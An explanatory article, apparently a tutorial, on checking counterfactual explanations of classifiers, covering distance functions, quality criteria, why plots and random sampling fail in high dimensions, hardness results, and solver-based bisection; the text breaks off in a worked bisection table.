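# Checking counterfactual explanations of complex classifiers in high dimensions

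## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what would make one good?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a case for an automated system to decide it the other way. It is one of several ways to explain a machine-learning model's individual decisions, and it suits models that are too complicated to describe because it mentions only their inputs and outputs. It is usually applied to decisions with consequences for people, such as those on credit, bail or hiring. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that a higher salary would have secured the loan, and the applicant might treat that as a reason, as grounds for a complaint or as advice. Engineers use counterfactual explanations to look for faults in a model. Auditors use them to compare how far the rejected members of different groups are from approval, and take the difference as evidence about fairness.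 All of these uses depend on the explanation being right, but nobody can see whether it is once a model has dozens of features and a curved boundary between its decisions.

### A rejected loan applicant

An invented lender records three features of each applicant: annual income, savings and the number of open loans. Its model adds one point for every £1,000 of income and half a point for every £1,000 of savings, subtracts five points for every open loan, and approves anyone with 32 points or more. An applicant with an income of £32,000, savings of £4,000 and two open loans has 32 + 2 − 10 = 24 points, so the lender rejects the application. One counterfactual explanation of the rejection is that if the applicant's income had been £40,000, with everything else the same, the total would have been 32 and the lender would have approved the loan.

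The lender's model is a classifier, a rule that assigns one of a fixed set of decisions to every combination of feature values. The applicant's actual case is the factual. The case with an income of £40,000 is a counterfactual, an alternative case for which the same model gives the other decision. Each case is a point in feature space, which has one dimension per feature, and the decision boundary is the surface where the decision changes. This lender's boundary is a flat plane made up of all the cases with exactly 32 points.

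An income of £1 million would also have secured the loan, but the applicant would learn very little from that. This is why researchers are interested in the nearest counterfactual, the one at the smallest distance from the factual.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, treat the search as constrained optimisation. With their two kinds of constraint in one line, the problem is:

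$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x}\; d(x, x^{F}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \neq h(x^{F}),\quad x \in \mathcal{P},\quad x \in \mathcal{A}(x^{F})$$

Here $x^{F}$ is the factual, $h$ is the classifier and $d$ is the distance function. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the plausible cases, those that resemble the data, and $\mathcal{A}(x^{F})$ contains the cases that this person could reach. "Nearest" is therefore defined only for a given distance and given constraints. Two methods that return different answers for the same applicant may both be correct if they use different versions of $d$, $\mathcal{P}$ or $\mathcal{A}$.

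Many search methods solve a softened version of the problem. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this one:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^{2} + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises a gap between the model's score $f(x')$ and the desired score $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the original case $x$. The weight $\lambda$ rises step by step until the score is close enough to the target. The optimiser is of the kind used to train neural networks, but here it adjusts the case while the model's weights stay fixed. It can stop at a local minimum, where no small change improves the result even though a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore started it from several random points and kept the nearest counterfactual found, which may not be the nearest that exists.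 For some models, exact solvers can find the nearest one.

### Distance functions

A distance function has to make pounds comparable with loans. The simplest common choice is the range-normalised L1 distance, which divides the change in each feature by the feature's range $R_k$ in the data and adds up the results:

$$d_{\text{range}}(x, x^{F}) = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x_k^{F}|}{R_k}$$

A widely used alternative replaces $R_k$ with the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Karimi and colleagues like this weighting because it corrects for differences in scale and a few extreme values hardly affect it. A cruder measure, the L0 distance, counts the features that change.

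Gower distance is for data that mix numbers with categories. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, define it as an average over the $p$ features:

$$d_G(x, x^{F}) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \delta_k$$

For a numerical feature, $\delta_k$ is the change divided by the range. For a categorical feature it is 1 if the category changes and 0 if it does not. Ordered categories can be treated as numbers, as in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which replaces them with their ranks.

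Suppose that incomes in the lender's data run from £10,000 to £110,000, with a MAD of £8,000. Savings run from nothing to £400,000, with a MAD of only £4,000, because most people save little and a few save a great deal. Open loans run from none to eight, with a MAD of one. Three counterfactuals each bring the applicant to exactly 32 points:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Range-normalised L1 | MAD-weighted L1 |
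|---|---|---|---|
| A: income rises by £8,000 | 1 | 0.080 | 1.000 |
| B: savings rise by £16,000 | 1 | 0.040 | 4.000 |
| C: income rises by £3,000 and one loan closes | 2 | 0.155 | 1.375 |

B is half as far away as A by the range-normalised distance, but four times as far by the MAD-weighted distance. With no categorical features here, Gower distance is a third of the range-normalised distance, so it ranks A and B in the same order. The few very rich savers make the range so wide that £16,000 counts for little, while the MAD reflects how much savings vary among ordinary applicants.

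Each of the two counterfactuals is the nearest under one of the distances, which is easy to prove for this lender. The applicant needs eight more points. Under the range-normalised distance, each point adds 0.005 to the distance if it comes through savings, 0.01 through income and 0.025 through closing loans, so no counterfactual can be closer than 8 × 0.005 = 0.04, which is B's distance. Under the MAD weighting, income adds the least distance per point, 0.125, so the minimum is 8 × 0.125 = 1, which is A's distance. The proof works because the distance per point for each feature is the same everywhere, which is not true of a nonlinear model.

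Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, entrance-exam score and earlier grade-point average. They asked what would bring each predicted grade to the average. For a student with an exam score of 30.5 and a grade-point average of 3.3, plain Euclidean distance led to a counterfactual with a score of 31.2 and a grade-point average of 4.4, which is above the usual American maximum of 4.0. When they divided each feature by its standard deviation, the counterfactual for the same student and model raised the exam score to 33.0 and left the grade-point average unchanged.

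So whoever picks the distance function also influences which reason the applicant hears. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) similarly argue that all explanations that highlight some features and withhold others are far more subjective than they look.

None of these formulas measures effort directly. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a new educational degree is hard to get however common degrees are in the data. They settle for scoring a categorical feature 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes, and let users set their own weights. Karimi and colleagues describe another proposal, which measures changes in population percentiles because moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile in school grades is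 thought to be harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. Distance is also usually the same in both directions, even though spending £500 is easier than saving it.

### The criteria of quality

The basic requirement is validity, which means that the model must give the counterfactual the other decision. Validity is also the only criterion with a settled test, since there are no clear guidelines for single measures of a counterfactual's quality beyond it, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

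Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the factual under the chosen distance. Sparsity is how few features change, on the theory that people can follow and act on a short list more easily than a long one. The two tend to go together, but in the table C changes more features than B and is still much nearer to the factual by the MAD-weighted distance.

A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles cases that occur in the data. At a minimum, each value must be one that the feature can take. The first search on the law students failed this requirement when it changed one student's race, coded as 0 or 1, to −0.65. Stricter definitions require the whole combination of values to be likely, or to lie near real examples. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compute the average distance from the counterfactual to its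 five nearest neighbours in the training data.

A counterfactual is actionable if the person could make the changes it describes. Karimi and colleagues sort features into those a person can act on, such as a bank balance; those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score; and those that never change, such as a birthplace. In their example of a counterfactual that is plausible but not actionable, the United States refuses a visa to a Middle Eastern doctoral student. A similar student from another country who has a visa is a plausible counterfactual, but the rejected student can do nothing to become that person.

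A method's coverage is the share of cases for which it returns a valid counterfactual that meets the constraints. Liedeker and colleagues ran an established method on three datasets and obtained valid counterfactuals for fewer than half the cases in each: 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in a dataset on obesity and 25 of 60 in one on heart disease. An average distance calculated only over the successes will be too small if the method fails mostly on cases far from the boundary.

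Improving a counterfactual on one criterion can also make it worse on another. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best on every criterion. Some of the methods that stayed closest to the original input produced counterfactuals in regions with little data.

### Recourse

Recourse is a person's ability to change an unfavourable decision by changing their own features. The recourse distance, the distance from a rejected person to a counterfactual, is a common proxy for the effort this would take. The average recourse distance over the rejected members of a group is called burden and is used as a measure of fairness.

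The substitution is convenient but imprecise. Karimi and colleagues distinguish the question of what profile would have led to approval from the question of what actions would have produced that profile. Answering the second requires knowing how features affect each other in the world. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays £6,000 more and, as a result, saves another £4,000. The total is then 38 + 4 − 10 = 32 points, enough for approval. This case has a MAD-weighted distance of 1.75, much larger than A's, but it required a smaller pay rise. The least demanding action therefore may not lead to the nearest counterfactual. Most of the literature still uses distance because a causal model of people's finances is much harder to obtain than a table of their features.

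### Origins, and the resemblance to adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues wrote about whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that an explanation could be useful without exposing the model's internal logic if it helped a person understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. Their example was an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The idea comes from philosophy, where David Lewis analysed "if S were the case, Q would be" as a claim about the closest possible world in which S holds. The wording of the abstract changed from "closest possible world" in 2017 to "close possible world" in the version published in 2018, *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box*, and a close counterfactual is much easier to supply than the closest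 one.

Computer scientists already knew almost the same calculation as a way to attack classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Wachter and colleagues called it "a counterfactual by a different name", but noted that attacks tend to make small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change few. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ in whether the changes mean something to a person, who can make sense of a change in income but not of a change in scattered pixels. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which counterfactual and adversarial methods coincide, and derive upper bounds on the distance between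 their solutions.

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) disagrees with the claim that the two are equivalent. A classifier that was always right would still have counterfactuals, since some inputs would fall in another class, but it would have no adversarial examples, since it would never err. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified. Freiesleben considers a second distinction less essential, but it bears more directly on checking. An attacker can use any error that lies close enough to the original input, whereas a counterfactual should be as close as possible. A search method borrowed from adversarial attack research may therefore find usable attacks and still overstate how far a person is from approval.

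### Four questions for a check

A check on a counterfactual can ask any of these:

1. Does the decision change?
2. Is this the nearest such case?
3. Is the case realistic?
4. Does it support what the reader will infer from it?

Running the model once on a counterfactual shows whether the decision changes. Checking that no closer counterfactual exists is much harder, because the claim covers all the cases that the search did not return. A single closer counterfactual refutes it, but proving it requires an argument that covers every case within the reported distance, as the price per point did for the invented lender. The model's output has no bearing on whether the counterfactual is realistic, which has to be checked against data.

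Readers can draw false conclusions from a counterfactual explanation that is not the nearest one. Freiesleben imagines a woman whose application is rejected, and two alternative applications that would be approved. The two alternatives differ only in gender, which the closer one leaves unchanged. If she sees only the farther one, she will wrongly conclude that the model rejected her partly because of her gender and so discriminated against her, although changing her gender made no difference to the model's decision.

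Even a correct nearest counterfactual can mislead. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments, with 364 participants in total, in which people who read counterfactual explanations became more likely to regard the features as real-world causes. A model built on correlations does not justify that conclusion. Telling people that such systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, reduced the effect. Freiesleben also describes a risk of treating counterfactuals as advice. An applicant who spends five years reaching the required salary may then be rejected for being five years older, or because the bank now uses a different model.

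## Why can a counterfactual not be checked by looking at it?

A counterfactual is a list of feature values, which does not show whether a closer case would also have changed the decision. To judge that, a reader needs to see the decision boundary around the factual. This is easy with two features, but with twenty, each of the usual substitutes for a direct view omits or distorts something the reader needs for the check.

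### The two-feature plot

Suppose the invented lender looks only at income and savings, and treats everyone as having two open loans. It then approves anyone whose income plus half their savings is at least £42,000. On a plot of income against savings, the boundary is a straight line, and the applicant, with £32,000 and £4,000, is a dot on the rejected side. Cases at a given range-normalised distance from the applicant form a diamond around the dot. A reader can draw a small diamond and enlarge it until it touches the line. They meet at counterfactual B, where savings are £20,000 and income is unchanged, at a distance of 0.04. If the lender had reported counterfactual A, at 0.08, the reader would see part of the approved area inside the diamond through A and would know that closer counterfactuals exist.

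This works even if the boundary is not straight. Someone can run the model on a fine grid of cases and colour each one by its decision. A bend or a separate region of approvals will show up unless it is smaller than the grid's spacing. The plot is enough to check the counterfactual because it shows every case within the reported distance.

### Grids and region maps

Extending the grid to many features is impractical. With ten values per feature, a grid has 100 cells for two features and 10^20 for twenty. At a million cells a second, the model would take about three million years to label the larger grid.

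Even the finished grid would be too coarse. Suppose each cell is a tenth of each feature's range wide and the model labels the case at the cell's centre. A case in the corner of the cell differs from the centre by 0.05 of the range in every feature. Under the range-normalised distance, these differences add up to 0.1 for two features and 1.0 for twenty, while counterfactual A is only 0.08 from the factual.

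A more efficient map uses small cells only where the decision changes. Becker, Burkart and colleagues built one in *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*. Their method halves the feature space along every dimension and runs the model on random cases in each resulting box. If all the cases in a box get the same decision, the method gives the whole box that label. Otherwise it divides the box again, until no mixed boxes remain or it reaches a maximum depth. To explain a decision, it looks for the closest box with a different label.

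This method worked well with few features but took too long to compute at around 12 to 15. Each cut turns one box into $2^D$ boxes, where $D$ is the number of features, which gives 4,096 boxes for 12 features, 32,768 for 15 and more than a million for 20. The boxes' labels are also only guesses based on random cases. An illustration of the method shows six cases per box. If approvals filled 1% of a box, six random cases would miss them all 94% of the time, and the map would show the whole box as rejected.

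### Slices and projections

Another option is to plot two features at a time and hold the others at the applicant's values. With $n$ features, there are $n(n-1)/2$ such plots, or 190 for twenty features. In *Decision Boundary Visualization for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Sohns, Garth and Leitte (2023) consider the number of plots overwhelming once $n$ reaches two digits.

A reader who studied all 190 plots would still see only cases that differ from the factual in at most two features, because each plot holds the other 18 fixed. A model might approve the applicant if income and savings each rose by £1,000 and one loan closed, but reject the applicant if any of the three changes were missing. Every plot would then show only rejections near the applicant.

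Two-feature slices can make the boundary look too far away even when it is flat. Suppose there are twenty features on a common scale, and a flat boundary lies at a Euclidean (straight-line) distance of 1 from the factual, tilted equally towards all of them. The nearest counterfactual changes every feature by $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. If only two features may change, each must change by about 2.24, and the distance becomes $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. All 190 plots would therefore show the boundary more than three times too far away. A slice can never make the boundary look too close, because any counterfactual in it is also a counterfactual in the full space. Its distance is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum, but the slice gives no lower limit.

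A projection is meant to represent all the features in one picture, with similar cases placed close together on a page. Some distortion is unavoidable, because 21 cases can all be equally far from one another in twenty dimensions, but only three can on a flat page. Drawing on earlier research, Sohns and colleagues list three problems with nonlinear projections. These projections typically provide no way to convert a point on the page back into a full set of feature values, which the software needs to colour the gaps between cases. They also tend to produce uninterpretable noise where the classes mix. Finally, the distance to the boundary on the page does not match the distance in feature space, so these projections cannot be used to check proximity.

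Sohns and colleagues therefore went back to flat slices, but chose them differently. Their software finds the two directions in which the factual's nearest neighbours in the data vary most, and shows the plane through the factual along those directions. Distances within the plane are accurate, and several features can change together in ways that are common among similar people. A user can see the shape of the boundary in that plane, explore what would happen if a group of features changed, and pick out a valid counterfactual. The plane may not meet the boundary near the factual, or at all. Sohns and colleagues accept this because they think counterfactual reasoning needs a close boundary that the person could act on, not necessarily the closest one. That is reasonable for exploring a decision. However, the picture cannot confirm that a counterfactual is the nearest, although it can refute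 that claim by showing a closer one.

### Random sampling

Someone who cannot see the surroundings of the factual might sample them instead, by running the model on random cases at a given distance. In high dimensions, even if the model rejects all of 10,000 such cases, the boundary can be much closer than that distance. This can happen even with the simplest possible boundary.

If a flat boundary lies at Euclidean distance 1 from the factual in $d$ dimensions, we can choose axes that put the factual at the origin and make the boundary the plane where the first coordinate equals 1. We then draw 10,000 random points on a sphere of radius $r$ around the factual. Each point is $ru$, where $u$ is a random unit vector, and it lies beyond the boundary if $u_1 > 1/r$. The probability that a single point lies beyond the boundary is the fraction of the sphere's surface in the cap that the plane cuts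 off.

That share depends heavily on the dimension. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$ and a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 100 dimensions, a random step of length 1 moves only about 0.1 towards the boundary or away from it. Almost all of the step goes sideways. The exact share is

$$s(r,d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{1-1/r^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

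where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistical software includes. On average one of the 10,000 points crosses when $s(r,d) = 1/10{,}000$. Solving for $r$ gives these radii:

| Dimensions | Typical movement towards or away from the boundary, per unit of step | Radius at which one crossing is expected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.0002 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
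| 100 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 8.5 |

A rough calculation shows where the numbers come from. In high dimensions, $u_1$ is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a normal variable lands more than 3.72 standard deviations above its mean about once in 10,000 draws. So $1/r \approx 3.72/\sqrt{d}$, or $r \approx \sqrt{d}/3.72$, which gives 2.7 for 100 dimensions and 8.5 for 1,000. In ten dimensions the approximation is too inaccurate, so the exact formula is needed.

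With 1,000 features, the sampler has to search at 8.5 times the true distance before a crossing becomes likely. Stopping earlier gives false reassurance. In 100 dimensions, the chance that any of 10,000 points at twice the true distance crosses the boundary is about 1 in 2,000, so the sampler will almost certainly return only rejections. Drawing more points hardly helps, since it would take about $10^{39}$ of them to expect one crossing at 1.1 times the true distance.

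This failure comes from the sampling, not the boundary, because a flat boundary is easy to find with a gradient. A linear model has a score $w \cdot x + b$ and changes its decision where the score is zero. The gradient, which points in the direction the score rises fastest, is $w$ everywhere and is perpendicular to the boundary, so the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. Someone who can read only the scores can still compute the gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes 1,001 runs of the model for 1,000 features.

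### Boundaries that are not flat

The shortcut works for a linear model because the gradient at the factual describes the boundary everywhere. In a nonlinear model, the gradient describes only the area close to the factual, and the nearest counterfactual may lie in a direction that looks unpromising from that point.

Suppose that the lender, using all three features again, adds a subsidised scheme that approves anyone with an income of at most £31,000 and savings of at least £5,000. The applicant has an income of £32,000 and savings of £4,000, so narrowly fails both conditions. A case with exactly £31,000 and £5,000 is at a range-normalised distance of 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, much closer than B at 0.04. But a search that follows the points total will not find it, because the total falls from 24 to 23.5 on the way there. The search will move towards higher income and savings and may well end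 at B, which is valid but only a local minimum. The overshoot (the reported distance minus the true one) would then be 0.0275, more than twice the true distance.

Here a plot of income against savings would reveal the second approval region. If the scheme also required a third feature that the applicant lacked, no pairwise plot would show it. Starting the search from several random points helps only if at least one of them leads to the right region, and when there are many features, very few starting points may lead to a small region.

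For some models, the gradient gives the search no direction. A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes, called leaves, and assigns the same score to every case in a leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of a random forest, which averages many trees. Neural networks can also have flat areas, where small changes to any feature don't change the score. The boundary may be close even where the gradient is zero.

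### Computational hardness

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm could avoid these problems quickly for every model.

Complexity theory treats a problem as efficiently solvable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Deciding whether a model has a counterfactual within distance $k$ is usually in NP, since the counterfactual itself is the proof. Showing that a counterfactual is the nearest requires a "no" for every smaller distance, and a "no" has no such obvious proof. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and an NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. A polynomial-time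 algorithm for any NP-hard problem would mean that P = NP, which most researchers believe to be false.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected the known results for different models. The main ones for an ordinary counterfactual, without plausibility constraints, are:

| Model | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
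|---|---|
| Perceptron (one weighted sum and a threshold) | Polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | Polynomial time |
| ReLU neural network | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of perceptrons | NP-complete |
| Tree ensemble | NP-hard |
| k-nearest neighbours, continuous features | NP-complete for L1 distance, polynomial time for Euclidean distance |

The original invented lender is a perceptron, for which the closest approved point is easy to find. It is also easy to find for a single tree, because an algorithm can go through the leaves that give approval, find the closest point in each and keep the best. A hundred trees with a thousand leaves each have $10^{300}$ combinations of leaves. Most of these are empty, but nobody knows a quick way to find the relevant ones in every case. ReLU networks, the most common kind of neural network in this literature, have a similar structure. Each unit outputs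 its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear for any fixed pattern of active and inactive units. A hundred units have about $10^{30}$ possible patterns.

The proofs build models in which finding a counterfactual requires solving a known hard problem. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) uses 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other". The proof turns each of the $T$ clauses into a small tree that outputs 1 when the clause is true and $-T$ when it is false, and the ensemble adds up the outputs. With three clauses, the total is 3 if all are true and at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 if any is false, so a case with a positive score is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. For tree ensembles, even finding some counterfactual, at any distance, is therefore NP-complete.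 In practice, finding one is often easy because the data usually contain people whom the model approved, and the paper acknowledges that ensembles from common training methods may be much easier than the worst case.

For neural networks, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) relies on the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of junctions that includes at least one end of every street. A network can have one yes-or-no feature per junction and change its decision only when the junctions whose features change cover every street. Finding the fewest features that must change then gives the smallest cover. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that even for networks with one layer and a single output, it is NP-hard to decide whether any permitted input leads to a given kind of output.

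Even approximating the minimum distance is hard. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an L1 distance within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the minimum for every network with $n$ neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. Artelt and colleagues study the weighted sum of prediction error and distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed. They prove that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and k-nearest neighbours, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within even an exponentially large factor of the best. Their theorems assume binary features, and the factor applies to the whole sum, so they do not show that reported distances will be exponentially wrong.

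Adding realistic requirements can make easy cases computationally hard. For example, finding the nearest counterfactual for a perceptron becomes NP-complete if the counterfactual must also be plausible, as measured by a ReLU network.

Some older papers make the stronger claim that such problems need exponential time. Many of them relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The proof's algorithm is faster than exponential but much slower than polynomial. P versus NP remains open, so the NP-hardness results stand. The algorithm is unlikely to change practice. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog, predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the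 standard method for solving such problems.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) ties the difficulty to the number of features. It studies the problem of deciding whether any input to a two-layer ReLU network produces a positive output. A known algorithm takes time that grows roughly as $n^{d-1}$ for $n$ neurons and $d$ features, which is manageable for two features but not for twenty. The paper proves that the problem is "W[1]-hard" in the number of features. Under a standard assumption, this means that in every algorithm's running time, the exponent of $n$ depends on $d$. A more precise bound in the same theorem relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and is no longer supported.

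These statements all concern the worst case, so they do not show whether a particular bank's model is hard to analyse or how large the errors of ordinary search methods are. But they do explain why designers have had to compromise. Karimi and colleagues surveyed more than 50 technical papers and found that every tool fell short on at least one of optimality, full coverage, speed and the ability to work with limited access to the model.

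Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers might look for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the closest one, since imperfect explanations are often useful. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to help an applicant, but it is less helpful to an auditor who compares groups by their average distances, because the auditor uses the distance as a measurement.

### What an explanation reveals about the model

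Even unlimited computing power would not help a person who receives the explanation but has no access to the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, if the model is sufficiently complex, such a person can learn nothing from most kinds of explanation about how it treats other cases.

The argument starts from what the recipient already knows. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of all decision functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees. Once the applicant hears the decision, only the functions that give the factual the same output remain possible, and these form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation narrows this to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions for which the explanation would also be correct. Now draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other cases, and write $\mathcal{F}|_S$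 for all the patterns of outputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce on it. The explanation is informative if

$$\Pr_{S}\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

To be informative, an explanation must have some chance of ruling out a pattern that was possible before, on a randomly drawn sample of some size. A true explanation can fail this test. For example, repeating the decision back to the applicant is accurate but rules out nothing new.

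The bank gives the first applicant a counterfactual that is valid but not necessarily nearest. The model could approve or reject each of three other applicants, which makes eight possible patterns of decisions. If the model could be any continuous function, all eight remain possible, because a continuous function can take any values at a finite set of points. It can therefore give the right decisions for the factual and the counterfactual and any decisions for the other three applicants.

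An exact nearest counterfactual, by contrast, implies that every case closer to the factual gets the same decision as the factual. If one of the three other applicants is closer than the counterfactual, the model must reject that person too, and only four patterns remain.

The theorem generalises this example. Merely valid counterfactuals are uninformative if the class contains all decision trees of any depth, all continuous functions or all differentiable functions, while exact nearest counterfactuals are informative for all three. The theorem assumes tabular data with numerical features and a distribution that gives some probability to every region of the feature space. Merely valid counterfactuals stay uninformative even when they are collected for any finite number of people.

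Günther and colleagues find that the nearest counterfactual that changes only one feature is also uninformative for complex classes. The search covers only the lines through the factual along each axis, and these lines take up no volume, so a random case almost never falls on one. The planes shown in the 190 pairwise plots also take up no volume, so even if every plot were correct, a sufficiently flexible model could classify the points between the planes in any way.

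If the model is known to be simple, a counterfactual can limit what the model does elsewhere. A tree of depth at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and fitting the counterfactual can use up one that the tree would need to produce some other pattern. A Lipschitz bound $L$ also helps, because it limits how much the score can change per unit of distance. If the decision changes at a score of zero, the counterfactual has a score of 0.3, and $L = 2$, then every point within 0.3/2 = 0.15 of the counterfactual gets the same decision. The bank would have to disclose both the score and the bound, and the applicant would have to trust both numbers.

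A counterfactual also counts as "informative" if the region it rules out has any positive probability, however small. In high dimensions, the region that a nearest counterfactual rules out can contain almost no cases. If cases are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, a circle of radius 0.5 around the centre contains 79% of them. In a twenty-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, a ball of radius 0.5 around the centre contains about one in 40 million. An exact counterfactual may therefore be informative in the technical sense but tell an applicant very little about other people.

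The strongest objection to the negative result is that it considers only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Real models are trained on data and are not arbitrary functions, so a valid counterfactual may well make some behaviour more likely without proving anything. The paper leaves such probabilistic inferences to future research, and accepts that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. But a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether the bank's model supports such inferences. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, therefore want providers to state how far each explanation holds.

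An auditor who has the full model has nothing left to infer, because $\mathcal{F}$ then contains a single function. The auditor still has to solve the computational problem of showing that no case within the reported distance gets the other decision.

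## Can a counterfactual be proved to be the nearest one?

An auditor who has the full model can often prove that a counterfactual is the nearest one, up to a small tolerance. The proof comes from a solver, a program that either finds a case meeting a list of conditions or proves that none exists. When a solver proves that there is no counterfactual within a given distance, the proof covers every case within that distance, including those that a plot or random sample would miss. The main obstacle is time, since a general-purpose solver can take hours even on a neural network with 20 units.

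### Bisection with a solver

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, turned the search for the nearest counterfactual into a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method, MACE, first translates the model into logic. For a decision tree, each leaf becomes a statement such as "income is above £35,000, savings are at most £6,000 and the decision is a rejection", and the tree becomes the statement that one of these holds. For a neural network, each ReLU unit with input $z$ and output $a$ becomes

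$$(a = z \wedge z \geq 0) \;\vee\; (a = 0 \wedge z < 0)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The distance and the constraints become formulas too. If a person's age cannot change, for example, the formula sets it equal to its value in the factual. The full question is whether any case $x$ satisfies

$$h(x) \neq h(x^{F}) \;\wedge\; d(x, x^{F}) \leq \delta \;\wedge\; x \in \mathcal{P} \;\wedge\; x \in \mathcal{A}(x^{F})$$

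for a chosen distance $\delta$. MACE passes this to an SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories"), which combines logic with arithmetic. The solver either returns such a case or reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

MACE then bisects on $\delta$. Distances are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so it starts with those values as its lower and upper limits and tries the midpoint. The midpoint becomes the new upper limit if the solver finds a counterfactual, and the new lower limit if it doesn't. Each call halves the gap between the limits, so a tolerance of 0.001 takes 10 calls and a tolerance of 0.00001 takes 17.

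A model with one feature shows the whole procedure. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone for whom

$$\text{ReLU}(0.2 - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 0.6) > 0$$

This approves everyone below 0.2 and everyone above 0.6. An applicant at $x = 0.5$ is therefore 0.1 away from approval. (Strictly, no approved case is the nearest, because the lender rejects 0.6 itself, but approved cases come as close to that distance as one likes.) The score is zero everywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, so its gradient at the factual is zero as well. A gradient search that starts there has no reason to move in either direction, and the distance penalty keeps it where it is. The solver has no such difficulty:

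| Call | $\delta$ | Cases within $\delta$ of the factual | Any approved? | Limits on the distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Yes | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 to 0.625 | Yes | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.438 to 0.563 | No | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.09375 | 0.406 to 0.594 | No | 0.094 to 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.109375 | 0.391 to 0.609 | Yes | 0.094 to 0.109 |

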